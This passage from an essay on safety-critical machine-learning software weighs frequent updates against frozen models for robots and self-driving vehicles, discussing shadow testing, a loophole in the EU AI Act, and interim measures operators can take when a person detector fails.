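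The case also shows how the American system differs from one that requires prior approval. Waymo didn't need permission to install either the faulty version or the correction.

### Frequent updates or a frozen model?

The strongest reason for frequent updates is that a known fault endangers people until someone corrects it. If a builder learns in March that its detector misses people in new dark overalls, it can hardly justify waiting for next year's assessment before fixing the detector. A frozen model can also become less safe as its surroundings change. Security weaknesses need prompt correction too.

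After each update, part of the evidence gathered for the old model no longer applies. A faulty update can also reach the whole fleet overnight and endanger people near every robot, while a worn brake endangers only those near one. Builders can limit the damage by first running the new version on a few robots, without control of the brakes, and comparing its outputs with the old version's. This catches common errors quickly but misses almost all rare ones.

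The AI Act could give a company a financial reason not to improve an old, mediocre detector. A manufacturer that sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the Act's requirements for such systems take effect may keep selling identical units without meeting them. It loses this exemption if it significantly changes the design.

For the factory robot, it is better to freeze whatever triggers the protective stop and update the planner more freely, within limits that ordinary software enforces. If the stop depends partly on a learned detector, the builder should change the detector only to correct a demonstrated hazard or a measured decline, and should combine several corrections into one well-tested release if the danger allows the delay. The operator can protect people in the meantime. As soon as someone finds that the detector misses the new overalls, for example, the operator can slow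 the robots down, keep them out of the repair bay, or issue different overalls.
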